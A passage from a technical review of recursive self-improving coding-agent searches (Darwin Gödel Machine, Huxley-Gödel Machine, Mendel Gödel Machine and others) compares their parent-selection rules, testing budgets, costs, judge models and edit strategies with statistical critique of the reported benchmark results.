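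Iacob and colleagues combined HGM's search with the editable agents from *Hyperagents* and ran the combined system with GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks in whole repositories. At low reasoning effort, the model solved 68.8% of the held-out tasks in a simple scaffold and 75.0% in the scaffold the search found. This kind of search can therefore find useful changes on a hard benchmark even with a very strong model.

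Neither team compared HGM's way of choosing parents with another rule in these experiments. Iacob and colleagues state that an agent's own success rate poorly predicts how well its descendants will perform, but they take this from the HGM paper and don't retest it.

### Is the clade a better guide than the parent's score?

Darzi and colleagues come closer to a direct test, with twelve runs in each setting. They used HGM's rule and a rule that favours proposals from parents with high scores. Their own method also looks at the proposed edit. It converts the changed lines of code into eight numbers, adds the parent's score, and uses a simple linear formula to predict how well the child will do. All methods used the same number of tests, and the final scores come from tasks that played no part in the search:

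| Rule | HumanEval+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval+, GPT-4o | Polyglot, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 82.3% | 57.4% | 81.2% | 22.0% |
| Parent's score only | 85.3% | 60.4% | 84.2% | 23.0% |
| HGM's rule | 86.5% | 64.0% | 85.1% | 25.7% |
| Parent's score and the edit | 86.6% | 65.2% | 87.0% | 28.4% |

HGM's rule beat the parent's score in all four settings, by about 1 point on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, and about 3 points on Polyglot. Each Polyglot difference is roughly two standard errors, so this is better evidence than the original comparison.

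But HGM also had many more children to choose from. The score-based rule used most of its tests on 96 practice edits, which it needed to fit its formula, and then created only 24 children. HGM needed no practice edits and created 144 children on Polyglot and 176 on HumanEval+, so it might have won even with a worse rule for choosing parents. The paper is also inconsistent about whether its version of HGM chooses parents using the clade's results or only each agent's own.

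The method that looks at the edit did at least as well as HGM in every setting, with far fewer children. Its lead may be partly due to chance. On HumanEval+ with GPT-4o, for example, it was 1.9 points ahead, with a 95% interval of −0.9 to 4.7. Still, the results suggest that an edit's code contains useful information, which HGM's rule doesn't use until the new agent has taken some tests.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind HGM, studied the mismatch itself in *Beneath the Surface*. They formed four groups of four agents, two groups for customer-service tasks at a bank and two for coding tasks in a command-line terminal. Each agent had three children, and GPT-5.4 wrote all the edits using the same procedure. They then measured how much the children improved on their parent, using eight attempts at each test task.

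In all four groups, the children that improved most came from an agent other than the highest scorer. This is only weak evidence for the mismatch, because it would happen about 32% of the time if agents' scores were unrelated to their children's improvement. The measure of improvement also makes this result more likely. It subtracts the parent's test score from the children's, so the children of a parent with a lucky score automatically seem to have improved less. A strong parent's children could also improve little and still be the best in the group, which matters more when the goal is to find the best final agent.

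The same study measured how often existing selection rules, all of which rely on scores, would pick the parent whose children improved most. The rules picked that parent 17.5% and 8.8% of the time in the two banking groups, and 59.5% and 55.7% of the time in the two coding groups, compared with 25% for random choice. So scores may be a reasonable guide for coding agents and a bad one elsewhere, though two groups of each kind are far too few to settle this. The study tracked only one generation of children, so it can't show whether a parent with weak children would have had strong grandchildren.

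Judging parents by their descendants can also go wrong. *Organon* (2026) describes an AI system for scientific discovery that can revise its own search rules. In one run, the system scored each lineage by the higher of its own result and its best child's. This kept a parent with a result of 1.13× ahead of a candidate with 2.85×, and the two worst results in that batch followed. The system then cut the weight given to descendants to 5%. HGM is less exposed to this mistake because it averages over a clade instead of taking the best child. But CMP has a problem with a similar cause in a full tree, where an ancestor keeps getting credit for a good child even if modifying the ancestor again is pointless.

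### Are productive agents better editors?

Wang and colleagues want CMP to measure an agent's skill at improving itself, including its skill at producing agents that are good at improving themselves. But an agent without this skill can still have good descendants if they inherit its good code or if its code is easy to improve.

The banking and coding groups in *Beneath the Surface* show how much the code alone might matter. The same procedure edited every agent, so differences in editing skill could not affect the results. Even so, the largest average improvement among any one parent's children ranged from 19.6 points in one group to −2.0 in another, where every parent's children got worse on average.

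HGM's results don't show whether its agents became better at modifying themselves or whether the search became better at finding code worth building on. Distinguishing between these would require a fixed-editor comparison like the DGM's, in which the first agent makes every modification. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that HGM has no such comparison at a matched budget.

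## How much testing does each agent need, and what does a run cost?

The DGM's run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Almost all of that money went to testing agents rather than writing them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that attempting 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $350, or nearly $6 per attempt, which is enough to roughly reconstruct the total cost.

If all 80 new agents took the first ten tasks and the 41 that worked took 50 more, they made 2,850 attempts, which would cost about $16,600. An edit is also a coding task done with the same model, so if one edit cost about as much as one attempt, all 80 edits cost less than $500. The remaining $5,000 or so probably went on the longest tests, which only the strongest agents took, and on the better agents' extra model use.

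This is only an estimate. The same calculation for the run that always edits the latest agent gives about $12,000, but the team reports about $10,000, perhaps because broken agents fail quickly and cheaply. Still, testing accounts for most of the cost under any plausible assumption. Even if an edit cost five times as much as an attempt, edits would make up only about a tenth of the bill.

Testing an agent on Polyglot is far cheaper, at about $5 for 60 exercises, because the exercises are short and the agents used o3-mini. Testing all 80 agents on 60 exercises would have cost at most $400. Claude still wrote the edits, so editing may have cost as much as testing in the Polyglot run.

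### Which agents get more tests in the DGM

The DGM lowers testing costs by evaluating agents in stages. On SWE-bench, a broken agent takes only the first ten tasks, which cost at most about $58. Only agents that rank in the top two and solve more than 40% of the first 60 tasks take the last 140, which cost about $800 per agent. Testing all 41 working agents on the full 200 tasks would have cost about $48,000, more than twice the actual cost of the whole run.

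On Polyglot, each agent first attempts ten exercises, and it attempts 50 more only if it solves at least five. This threshold is strict for a run whose first agent solved 14% of exercises. If the ten exercises are of average difficulty, an agent that can solve 30% passes only about 15% of the time, and one that can solve 50% still fails more than a third of the time.

The 40% threshold on SWE-bench is less harsh because it applies to 60 tasks, but some agents still fall on the wrong side of it. An agent with a true success rate of 45% misses the threshold about one time in four, and one with a true rate of 35% reaches it about one time in six.

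The stages also contain different mixes of tasks. Sphinx tasks make up 25 of the first 60 SWE-bench tasks (42%), but only 12.5% of all 200. An agent that solves a quarter of the Sphinx tasks and half of the others would score about 40% on the first 60 tasks and 47% on all 200, with no change in ability. The archive holds scores from both stages, and the formula for sampling parents does not distinguish between them.

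### How many tests it takes to rank two agents

If an agent solves a share $p$ of tasks on average and takes $n$ of them, its score has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Part of this comes from which tasks the agent happens to get, and part from the models, which Zhang and colleagues ran at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that makes their output vary between attempts. The table shows how often an agent with a true rate of 40% would rank above one with a true rate of 45%, counting half of all ties:

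| Tests per agent | Standard error at 40% | Chance that the weaker agent ranks higher | Cost per agent on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 points | 41% | $58 |
| 60 | 6.3 points | 29% | $350 |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 16% | $1,170 |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 5% | $2,920 |

These figures are somewhat pessimistic for the DGM. Its agents take the same tasks in the same order, so an easy set of tasks helps all of them equally. Still, a 5-point difference would equal two standard errors only if each agent took about 780 independent tests, which is more than SWE-bench Verified contains.

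The number of tests an agent needs depends on what the search uses the score for. Ten tests are plenty to check whether an agent can still edit files. Sixty are probably enough for choosing parents, since the search makes many such choices and can recover from a bad one. Choosing the final agent, or claiming that one search method beats another by a few points, takes hundreds of tests.

The winner's curse from the early stages also inflates the final scores. If 41 agents all have a true solve rate of 40%, the luckiest will score about 54% on its first 60 tasks. If it then attempts 140 more, it should solve about 40% of those, but its score on all 200 will still be about 44% because the lucky results stay in the total. The DGM's reported scores include the early results in the same way. Reporting only the score on the last 140 tasks would have removed most of the bias without any extra testing.

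### One agent and one task at a time

In the DGM, an agent that fails its first nine tasks of the 50-task stage still takes the other 41. Wang and colleagues object that these tests could have gone to an older agent that had better results. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) therefore decides before each test whether to create a new agent or give an existing one another task.

For each agent that still has tasks left, HGM draws a random number from

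$$\mathrm{Beta}\big(\tau(1 + n_{\text{pass}}),\ \tau(1 + n_{\text{fail}})\big)$$

and tests the agent with the highest draw. This is the same Thompson sampling that HGM uses to pick parents, except that here the counts cover only the agent's own tests, without its descendants. As before, $\tau$ starts at 1 and grows as the budget runs out.

Suppose one agent has failed all five of its tests and another has passed 12 of 20. Early in a run, the first agent would get the higher draw only about 1% of the time, so HGM in effect stops testing it after five tasks, where the DGM could have run 60. An agent that can solve 45% of tasks will still fail its first five about 5% of the time. HGM never removes such an agent, but it may not test it again for a long time.

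#### When to create another agent

HGM creates a new agent when

$$N^{\alpha} \geq |\mathcal{T}|$$

where $N$ is the number of tests so far and $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of agents in the tree. The rule comes from research on bandit problems with unlimited options, where a gambler can keep playing known slot machines or try a new one. A larger $\alpha$ gives more agents with fewer tests each. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.6:

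| Tests so far | Agents allowed | Average tests per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 24 | 8 |
| 800 | about 55 | 15 |
| 8,000 | about 220 | 36 |

New agents thus arrive quickly at first and more slowly later. If half of its new agents were broken, the DGM would use about 35 tests per agent, so 800 tests would be enough for only about 23 agents. HGM evaluates more than twice as many but collects much less information about most of them.

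Because HGM runs asynchronously and its tree starts with a single agent, all the early tests would go to the first few children to finish. To avoid this, HGM begins by having the first agent produce five children in parallel.

#### Which agent to return

At the end of the search, HGM can't simply return the agent with the highest score, because that might be one that passed its only two tests. It returns the "best-belief" agent, the one whose success rate is high even on a pessimistic reading of its results. Wang and colleagues describe this as the agent with the highest $\epsilon$ percentile and set $\epsilon = 1$, which presumably means the first percentile. (Their printed formula gives a probability instead of a percentile, and taken literally it would rate all agents equally at that setting.)

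For example, an agent that has passed 8 of 10 tests has a first percentile of about 43%, compared with about 52% for an agent that has passed 120 of 200. HGM would therefore return the second agent, although its score is 20 points lower. The DGM's stages also reduce the risk of favoring an agent for a high score on few tests, but more crudely, by giving the leading agents a longer test.

#### Random tasks and unfair comparisons

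HGM draws each agent's tasks at random, so equally good agents can get different scores because one drew easier tasks. The DGM avoids this problem by using a fixed task order. If half the tasks in a benchmark are easy, with a success rate of 80%, and the other half are impossible, an agent that draws seven easy tasks out of ten will score about 56%, while an equally good agent that draws three will score about 24%.

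*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) criticises HGM for comparing agents that have taken different tests, and gives every agent the same 50 exercises instead. The unfairness shrinks as agents take more tests and disappears once two agents have attempted the whole set. But HGM gives most agents only a few tests, so the unfairness affects most of the tree.

A better choice of tasks could also make each test more informative. A task that every agent solves, or that none can solve, doesn't help identify the better agent. The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) is more likely to test an agent on tasks that some agent has already failed. This avoids many tests that everyone passes, but an agent's pass rate no longer estimates its score on the whole benchmark.

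### Three bills in three currencies

The reports on the DGM, HGM and MGM each measure the cost of a SWE-bench run differently:

| Source | Search | Tests | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | DGM | at least 2,850 (estimate) | $22,000, about two weeks |
| Wang and colleagues | DGM | 800 | 1,231 CPU-hours |
| Wang and colleagues | HGM | 800 | 517 CPU-hours |
| Liu and colleagues | HGM | 200 | 93 hours on eight H100 GPUs |
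| Liu and colleagues | MGM | 200 | 96 hours on eight H100 GPUs |

These figures can't be converted into one another. The $22,000 is mostly the price of calls to a commercial model. The CPU-hours measure how long the search kept ordinary processors reserved, including time spent waiting for a model to reply, but they exclude the model's own computation. A CPU-hour usually costs a few cents to rent, so 517 of them would be a tiny part of the total cost. The HGM team spent about $5,000 on all its experiments, including those with the DGM and SICA. The GPU time in the last two rows does include the model's computation, because the team that reported those rows ran an open-weight model itself, on computers that research centres provided.

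Comparisons within a study are safer. Liu and colleagues gave HGM and MGM the same 200 tests and 24 edits, and the two took almost the same time. An edit and a test also used similar numbers of tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. Testing would therefore account for roughly nine-tenths of the tokens, which agrees with the estimate for the DGM.

Ren and colleagues provide the best comparison of the DGM and HGM because they measured both in the same units on 60 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The table gives their results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash for both systems and for their own method, which tests no agents during the search. The number of edits is calculated from the rates and times they report.

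| | DGM | HGM | No task tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Edits | 25 | 59 | 80 |
| Tokens | 2.9 billion | 2.1 billion | 80 million |
| Time | 43 hours | 16 hours | 5 hours |
| Cost | $45 | $30 | $8 |
| Final score (average of three runs) | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |

With the same number of tests, HGM made more than twice as many edits as the DGM and finished in about a third of the time. It saved less money, and its final score was only one task higher. So the main benefits of testing one task at a time seem to be speed and more agents to choose from. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, costs were higher ($125, $90 and $20) but in the same order.

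Token counts are a poor guide to cost, even within this table. The DGM used 36 times as many tokens as the method without tests but cost only about six times as much. This is probably because a long test run sends the same text many times, and providers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed.

The cost of a DGM run fell from $22,000 to $45, mainly because models became cheaper. The later, $45 run made perhaps a quarter as many attempts, and each cost about six cents instead of nearly six dollars. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that falling prices would make such searches affordable. Ten runs at $45 each would cost less than testing one agent on 200 SWE-bench tasks did in 2025, so the field's habit of reporting single runs is getting harder to justify.

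### Asking a model to judge the code

Fu and colleagues tried to reduce testing by having a language model read the agents' code. Their system, SIFT, starts from the DGM's code. When SIFT creates an agent, a judge model compares the new agent with up to ten of the strongest existing agents, one at a time, and picks the one that looks better in each pair. The judge is not given any benchmark tasks or results.

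SIFT combines these verdicts with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into a ranking. It gives each agent $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ such that the chance that the judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}$$

An agent with strength 3 should thus win three-quarters of its comparisons with an agent of strength 1. SIFT then draws parents with probability

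$$P(i) \propto \exp\big(-\alpha\, r_b(i) - \beta\, r_a(i) - \eta \log(1 + v_i)\big)$$

where $r_b$ is the agent's rank by strength, $r_a$ is its rank by benchmark score, and $v_i$ is the number of times it has already been a parent. An agent still waiting for its test borrows its parent's score, so the search can build on it right away. The same two ranks decide which agents to test first.

This is attractive because comparisons cost much less than tests. One edit by GPT-5 mini costs $0.12, one comparison by GPT-5.4 costs $0.044, and a test on 50 Polyglot exercises with o3-mini costs $6.00. Ten comparisons therefore cost about 7% as much as the test.

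With o3-mini, SIFT created 30 agents in under five hours for $150, and the best solved 35.1% of the full Polyglot benchmark. Three more runs ended with scores between 32.0% and 35.6%. All four beat the DGM's 30.7%, although SIFT used a different model for the edits.

It's less clear that the judge produced the saving. At those prices, the 30 edits and all their comparisons cost at most $17, which leaves enough for about 20 full tests, so SIFT apparently still tested most of its agents. Much of the saving probably came from creating 30 agents instead of 80 and from not waiting for test results before making the next edit. A run with the same parallel design but no judge would show how much the verdicts add.

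A judge may also be biased toward certain kinds of edits. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a judge that keeps favouring familiar edits can suppress the unusual branches an archive is meant to preserve. Ren and colleagues saw a possible example when they used a SIFT-style judge to pick one of seven children in each round. The final agent did well on SWE-Bench Pro, scoring 85.0%, but scored only 46.0% on Polyglot, compared with 64.0% for the first agent. They ran this only once, so the result could be due to chance.

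### Predicting an edit's effect before testing it

Engineers who use evolutionary algorithms to optimise designs have long relied on surrogate models, which predict a test's result with less computation than running the test. AgentSquare (2025) applied the idea to agents by having a language model rank new combinations of existing parts, so that fewer needed testing.

Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, instead use predictions to improve edits. They added a forecasting program to the *Hyperagents* system. After an agent drafts an edit, the program uses a language model to predict how the edited agent would do on each task. If the predicted score, corrected for the program's usual error, is below the parent's actual score, the agent gets the forecast and one chance to revise the edit. The system then tests the child regardless of the forecast.

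Forecasts don't reduce the number of tests, but they may make each one more useful. Over 40 generations on Polyglot, the best score found so far averaged 0.306 with forecasts and 0.210 without (medians of five runs). On 166 exercises not used in the search, the selected agents outscored the first agent by 13.25 points with forecasts and 5.42 without.

Forecasts also use tokens. When Xie and colleagues gave both versions the same token budget, the advantage in average best score shrank from 46% to 10.9%, so most of the apparent gain per generation came from using more tokens in each generation.

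An agent also rewrites the forecasting program every few generations, and the new version replaces the old one only if it predicts later results better. New versions had the smaller error in 19 of 28 comparisons. If they were no better on average, a result at least this good would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

### Leaving out the tests altogether

Ren and colleagues went furthest in reducing testing, replacing task tests with basic checks on the code. In each round, their method makes seven children from one parent and combines compatible parts of these children into one new agent.

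These checks are nearly free, but they sometimes reject agents wrongly. In one run they rejected 7 of 48 experimental agents, six of them wrongly because a check on data types was too strict. This did little harm, because each round had several other agents to draw on.

To see what tests would add, the team ran a version that tested each of the seven children on the same 30 tasks and kept the best scorer. It scored 91.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, about 6 points higher than the method without tests. But it did worse on the two benchmarks that were not used to guide the search, scoring 70.0% instead of 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 62.0% instead of 69.3% on Polyglot. This was a single run, but the result is consistent with the DGM's poor transfer in the same study.

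The method also improved a stronger starting agent than the DGM's deliberately limited one. Ten rounds starting from mini-SWE-agent, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model, raised the score on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks from 71.7% to 83.3%, a gain of seven tasks. Scores rose by 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6 on Polyglot.

Without tests during the search, however, there is no way to tell when an update has made the agent worse. The team learned only by testing the agents afterwards that two of its accepted updates had lowered the score. Anyone who wants to use the result still needs to run one careful test at the end, preferably on several agents from the lineage and not only the last.

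## Does comparing agents and tasks lead to better modifications?

By the end of a search, an archive holds hundreds of records of agents attempting tasks. The DGM and HGM usually base each edit on the record of a single failed attempt. Liu and colleagues designed the Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) to use more of this evidence. It keeps HGM's search rules but changes the information given to the editing model. The name refers to Gregor Mendel, who worked out rules of inheritance through controlled comparisons of pea plants.

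### Three kinds of edit

MGM still uses what Liu and colleagues call clonal mutation, in which the editor reads the record of one failed task and changes the agent so that it avoids similar failures.

In MGM, a cross-task edit ("reaction-norm mutation") uses two records from the same agent on different tasks. At least one record must show a failure, and preferably both do. The editor looks for a pattern in the agent's behaviour and makes a general change to address it. If an agent invents function names in a Java exercise and a Rust exercise and fails both, the fault probably lies in the agent rather than the exercises.

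A cross-lineage edit ("cross-lineage hybridization") uses records from two agents that attempted the same task. If only one solved it, MGM edits the one that failed. The editor has to work out from the records what the successful agent did differently and build that behaviour into the failing agent's code. MGM never copies code from one agent to the other, so the child has only one parent and the archive remains a tree.

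As the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* puts it, one comparison holds the agent fixed and the other holds the task fixed.

Cross-lineage edits also weaken HGM's control over the search. HGM's rule may pick a promising agent, but if that agent solved the shared task, MGM uses it only as the example and edits the other agent. If both failed, MGM edits the one with the better record.

MGM picks at random among the kinds of edit that the archive allows. When all three are possible, it bases the edit on a single failure 10% of the time and on each of the two kinds of comparison 45% of the time.

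### The pool of failed tasks

A cross-lineage edit needs two agents that have attempted the same task, but HGM tests each agent on random tasks, and often on only a few. MGM therefore keeps a pool of every task that any agent has failed. When it chooses a new test for an agent, it gives each task the agent has not attempted a weight of $\beta$ if the task is in the pool and 1 if it is not. With $\beta = 3$, a task in the pool would be three times as likely to be chosen as one outside it. More agents would then attempt the same difficult tasks, which would make comparisons possible without extra tests.

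However, Liu and colleagues list $\beta = 1$ for all their experiments, which gives failed tasks no extra weight. If they listed it correctly, the pool had no effect on the reported results. MGM could probably work without the pool in runs this small, because two agents that have each taken eight random tasks out of 60 share at least one task about 70% of the time.

### How a second record narrows the search

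Suppose an agent fails an exercise that depends on five parts of its scaffold: reading the tests for the expected function names, editing files, running commands, handling long inputs and checking the result. One part is faulty, but the failure doesn't show which. An editor that picks a part at random has a one in five chance of picking the faulty one.

Suppose the same agent fails another exercise, which depends on reading the tests and on four parts that the first exercise doesn't use. If the same fault caused both failures, it must be in how the agent reads tests, because the exercises share nothing else.

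Another agent's success can also narrow the list of possible causes. Suppose a second agent solved the original exercise and differs from the first only in how it reads tests and how it checks results. The parts they share evidently work well enough for this exercise, so two possible causes remain, and picking one at random is right half the time.

Liu and colleagues turn this into a simple model. A scaffold has $L$ parts, each either right or wrong, and an agent solves a task only if all $k$ parts that the task needs are right. If the editor picks a part that really is wrong, it repairs it with probability $s$. The chances that one edit makes a repair are then

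$$p_{\text{single}} = s\,\frac{c}{k}, \qquad p_{\text{tasks}} \ge \frac{s}{1 + \frac{(k-1)^2}{L-1}}, \qquad p_{\text{lineages}} = s\,\frac{c}{c+h}$$

Here $c$ is the number of wrong parts that the failed task needs, and $h$ is the number of working parts that the comparison with the other agent does not rule out as causes. The middle formula assumes that the two failures share one wrong part. With $L = 100$, $k = 5$ and one wrong part causing the failure, a single-failure edit has a chance of $0.2s$ and a cross-task edit has a chance of at least $0.86s$.

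### What the additive model assumes

Liu and colleagues list four conditions for this advantage:

- Each failure has only a few causes.
- The failures in a cross-task comparison share a weakness.
- The other agent's record is informative.
- The editor can make use of the comparison.

The condition about shared weaknesses is hard to meet even within the model. If 20 of the 100 parts are wrong and each task needs five randomly chosen parts, two failures by the same agent share a wrong part only about 11% of the time. Real tasks overlap much more, since nearly all of them need a file editor. But MGM doesn't select pairs of failures that look alike, so it will sometimes search for a common cause that doesn't exist.

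The model also leaves out luck, because in it an agent with the right parts always solves the task. Real results vary between attempts, so the editor may attribute a lucky success to an unrelated behaviour.

The model is called additive because each part has one right setting, regardless of how the others are set. Scaffolds don't always work this way, because some edits, such as the DGM's two patches for repeated attempts, may help only in combination.

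Liu and colleagues also ran simulations, but these can't show whether comparisons help, because the size of the advantage is an input. When they gave all edits the same chance of a repair, MGM did about as well as HGM. When they made comparisons 1.2 to 2 times as likely to produce a repair, MGM did better. These results confirm that better edits would lead to a better search.

### Results against HGM

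For the main experiments, Liu and colleagues gave HGM and MGM the same first agent, the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 200 tests and 24 edits. They then took the agents that evolved on Polyglot and tested them, without further changes, on 60 tasks each from SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. The numbers of solved tasks in brackets are calculated from the percentages:

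| Tested on | First agent | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% (41) | 73.3% (44) | 78.3% (47) |
| Polyglot subset, apparently 59 exercises | 50.8% (30) | 77.9% (46) | 93.2% (55) |
| SWE-bench Pro, after evolving on Polyglot | 16.7% (10) | 13.3% (8) | 26.7% (16) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after evolving on Polyglot | 41.7% (25) | 43.3% (26) | 55.0% (33) |

On SWE-bench Verified, MGM's 5-point lead amounts to three tasks, which is well within the noise. Its lead of nine exercises on Polyglot is more convincing, at about 2.4 standard errors. MGM also did better on transfer. On the two unseen sets combined, its agent solved 49 of 120 tasks, while HGM's solved 34 and the first agent solved 35.

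The SWE-bench Verified agents also ranked in the same order with other models. MGM's agent solved 66.7% of the tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, four tasks more than HGM's, and 75.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, three tasks more.

These results suggest that MGM found a better Polyglot agent than HGM did. They are weaker evidence that MGM would do so again, because every Polyglot and transfer score in the table comes from the same pair of searches. HGM may also have been unlucky in its choice of final agent, which had taken only 14 tests during the search, compared with 35 for MGM's.

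Another pair of searches on SWE-bench Verified used Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model specialised for coding. The score rose from 33.3% to 40.0% with HGM and to 41.7% with MGM, a difference of one task. Liu and colleagues argue that comparisons help only if the model can reason well about why an agent failed, and Qwen3-Coder-Next does worse than Qwen3.6 on science and mathematics tests. This is plausible, but two models are too few to separate reasoning from everything else that differs between them. (The same discussion gives MGM's score with Qwen3.6 as 61.7%, which is below the first agent's score and presumably an error, since the tables all give 78.3%.)

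### What happens without one kind of comparison

Liu and colleagues repeated the Polyglot search twice, each time without one kind of comparison:

| Search | Edits available | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| HGM | Single-failure | 77.9% (46) |
| MGM without cross-lineage edits | Single-failure, cross-task | 74.6% (44) |
| MGM without cross-task edits | Single-failure, cross-lineage | 79.7% (47) |
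| Full MGM | All three | 93.2% (55) |

They conclude that both kinds of comparison contribute and that cross-lineage edits matter more. But neither reduced version clearly beat HGM, as one finished two exercises behind it and the other finished one exercise ahead. With the published weights, about 82% of edits in each version would still have been comparisons whenever the archive allowed them. If each kind of comparison makes a repair more likely, as the theory predicts, both versions should have finished well ahead of HGM.

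Cross-task and cross-lineage edits may only work well together. For example, cross-task edits might produce a useful habit that cross-lineage edits then spread. Or the full MGM run may have been lucky. These explanations are hard to tell apart with one run of each version, and three or four more runs of each would help more than another benchmark.

### What MGM's agents changed

The best Polyglot agent is three edits away from the first agent. A cross-lineage edit added an instruction to read the existing code and tests before writing anything. A cross-task edit then made the agent list the exact class names, function signatures and error messages that the tests require before writing code to match the list. Another cross-task edit added a loop that runs the tests and prompts the agent for repairs up to five times.

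The published code for that loop may have little effect. It counts a test run as a success unless the output contains the words "exit code" followed by a number other than zero, which test programs don't usually print. It also joins the words of a simple command with `&&`, so `pytest -rA --tb=short` becomes three separate commands. Unless the Bash tool corrects for this, the loop would often stop after its first round, whether or not the tests passed. The instruction to read the tests closely probably did more to raise the score.

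This agent solved 210 of the full 225 Polyglot exercises (93.3%), so its score didn't drop on exercises outside the subset, as the DGM's did. It did about equally well in all six languages, from 90% in Rust to 97% in Python. But the score may not be comparable with the DGM's 30.7%, because the DGM's agents couldn't see the official tests. Liu and colleagues state that their agents had no access to private tests either, but their best agent relies on test files that list the expected results. If these are the tests that grade it, the exercises are much easier than in the DGM's setting. HGM's agents presumably had the same files, so the comparison between HGM and MGM would still be fair.

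Liu and colleagues illustrate cross-lineage transfer with a JavaScript exercise about whether two chess queens can attack each other. Agents 1 and 2 failed it, but agent 2's descendants, agents 6 and 8, solved it after learning to treat tests as exact specifications. A cross-lineage edit then used agent 8's record to improve an agent from another branch, and the child, agent 15, also solved the exercise. This shows that a behaviour can spread this way, although a single success could also be luck. The agent that the search returned descends from agents 2 and 9, not from agent 15.

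Their example from SWE-bench is less reassuring. The edit adds useful general habits, such as discarding changes to files that seem unrelated to the issue. It also adds a 475-line file for tracing how Sphinx finds the documentation for a piece of code. This file can even recommend using comments when the usual documentation text is empty, which is a specific repair. Liu and colleagues present the edit as a general debugging skill, but the file helps only with a narrow class of Sphinx bugs. The subset contains many Sphinx tasks, so the search could reward such a tool.

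### Sharing experience within a group

Six months before MGM's comparisons appeared in the survey, *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) introduced GEA, a system in which two agents learn from each other in every round. GEA collects the patches that produced each agent, the agent's attempt at a randomly chosen task that it failed, and the log and result of that attempt. OpenAI's o1 uses the combined material to write directions for each agent, which then edits its own code.

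GEA's editor has more information than MGM's because it has access to the other agent's patches. But the comparison is less controlled because the two agents have usually failed different tasks, so a difference in behaviour could come from the agent or the task.

GEA also chooses parents differently from the DGM. It describes each agent by the list of test tasks it solved and measures novelty by how much that list differs from those of the four most similar agents. It then picks the two agents with the highest

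$$\text{score}(i) = \alpha_i \sqrt{\text{nov}(i)}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the agent's success rate and $\text{nov}(i)$ its novelty. Unlike the DGM's bonus for having few children, this measures something about how the agent behaves.

Weng and colleagues compared GEA with their own version of the DGM, which produced the same number of agents and used the same models. GEA scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and the DGM version scored 56.7%. On Polyglot, GEA scored 88.3% and the DGM version 68.3%. These large gaps combine the effects of sharing experience and choosing parents by novelty.

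The SWE-bench gap may also partly reflect different sets of tasks. The 71.0% score matches 355 of the full 500 tasks, but 56.7% of 500 isn't a whole number. It does match 34 of 60. GEA's overall rise from 20.0% may partly reflect a change of model, because the team replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the run.

Another of their results is more direct evidence for the value of a working example. When the researchers introduced bugs into the agents' scaffolds, GEA repaired them in 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 5 for the systems without sharing. A working agent's patches and log can show correct behavior to compare with the errors in a broken agent's log.

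Ren and colleagues also combine improvements, but they work from code and only combine those from children of one parent. Their model reads the children's patches and judges which new features complement, duplicate or conflict with each other and which are incomplete or too complex. Working from code lets the method carry over a feature whose workings don't show in a log, which MGM's editor would have to reinvent. But it doesn't address the harder problem of merging branches that have diverged.

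### Do the DGM's logs contradict MGM?

Rong He found that the DGM's edits were no more likely to fix the failure that prompted them than the parent's other failures. This could support Liu and colleagues, since a single failure may be too little evidence for a useful diagnosis. But it could also count against them, because if o1 gives the same general advice for almost any failure, a second record may not change that advice.

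The finding conflicts with the additive model, in which a single-failure edit repairs a part that the shown task needs and so should help that task far more than most others. With the simulation's settings and 20 wrong parts, such an edit would solve the shown task about 15% of the time and any other failed task less than 1% of the time. In the DGM's logs, the shown task had no such advantage. Real edits evidently had much broader effects than the additive model allows, at least with the language models the DGM used.

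MGM's benchmark results are consistent with the logs, because a higher final score doesn't measure how well any one edit was targeted. Comparisons could still be useful even if individual edits were poorly targeted, since cross-task edits are meant to help with many failures at once. In He's experiment with a tool-using agent, the editor repaired a failure about as often when given a similar failure as when given the failure itself, but much less often when given a failure of another type. A second record may therefore help most when both records show failures with the same cause, which is a reason to choose pairs more carefully than MGM does.

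A direct test would make many separate edits to the same parent agent, all starting from the same randomly chosen failure. The editor would see that failure alone, with another failure by the same agent, or with another agent's success on the same task. A control group would add an unrelated record of similar length, to check that any benefit comes from the comparison and not just from more text. Researchers would then test every child, including those with lower scores, on the shown task, the parent's other failures, tasks the parent had solved, and new tasks.

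MGM picks the kind of edit at random, so its logs could provide a first answer, but each run has only 24 edits, which is too few. If the change in score from parent to child varies as much as it did in the DGM's SWE-bench run, detecting a 3-point difference between two kinds of edit would take about 90 working children of each kind. Testing those 180 children on 60 tasks each would cost roughly $600 at the six cents per attempt that Ren and colleagues paid.

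## Can agents also rewrite the search procedure?

DGM agents can rewrite their own tools and workflow, but people wrote the rules for picking parents, filling the archive and diagnosing failures. Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and parent rules fixed because their computing budget was limited. These rules are code, so a coding agent could edit them too, but they warned that reaching the same scores might then take exponentially more compute.

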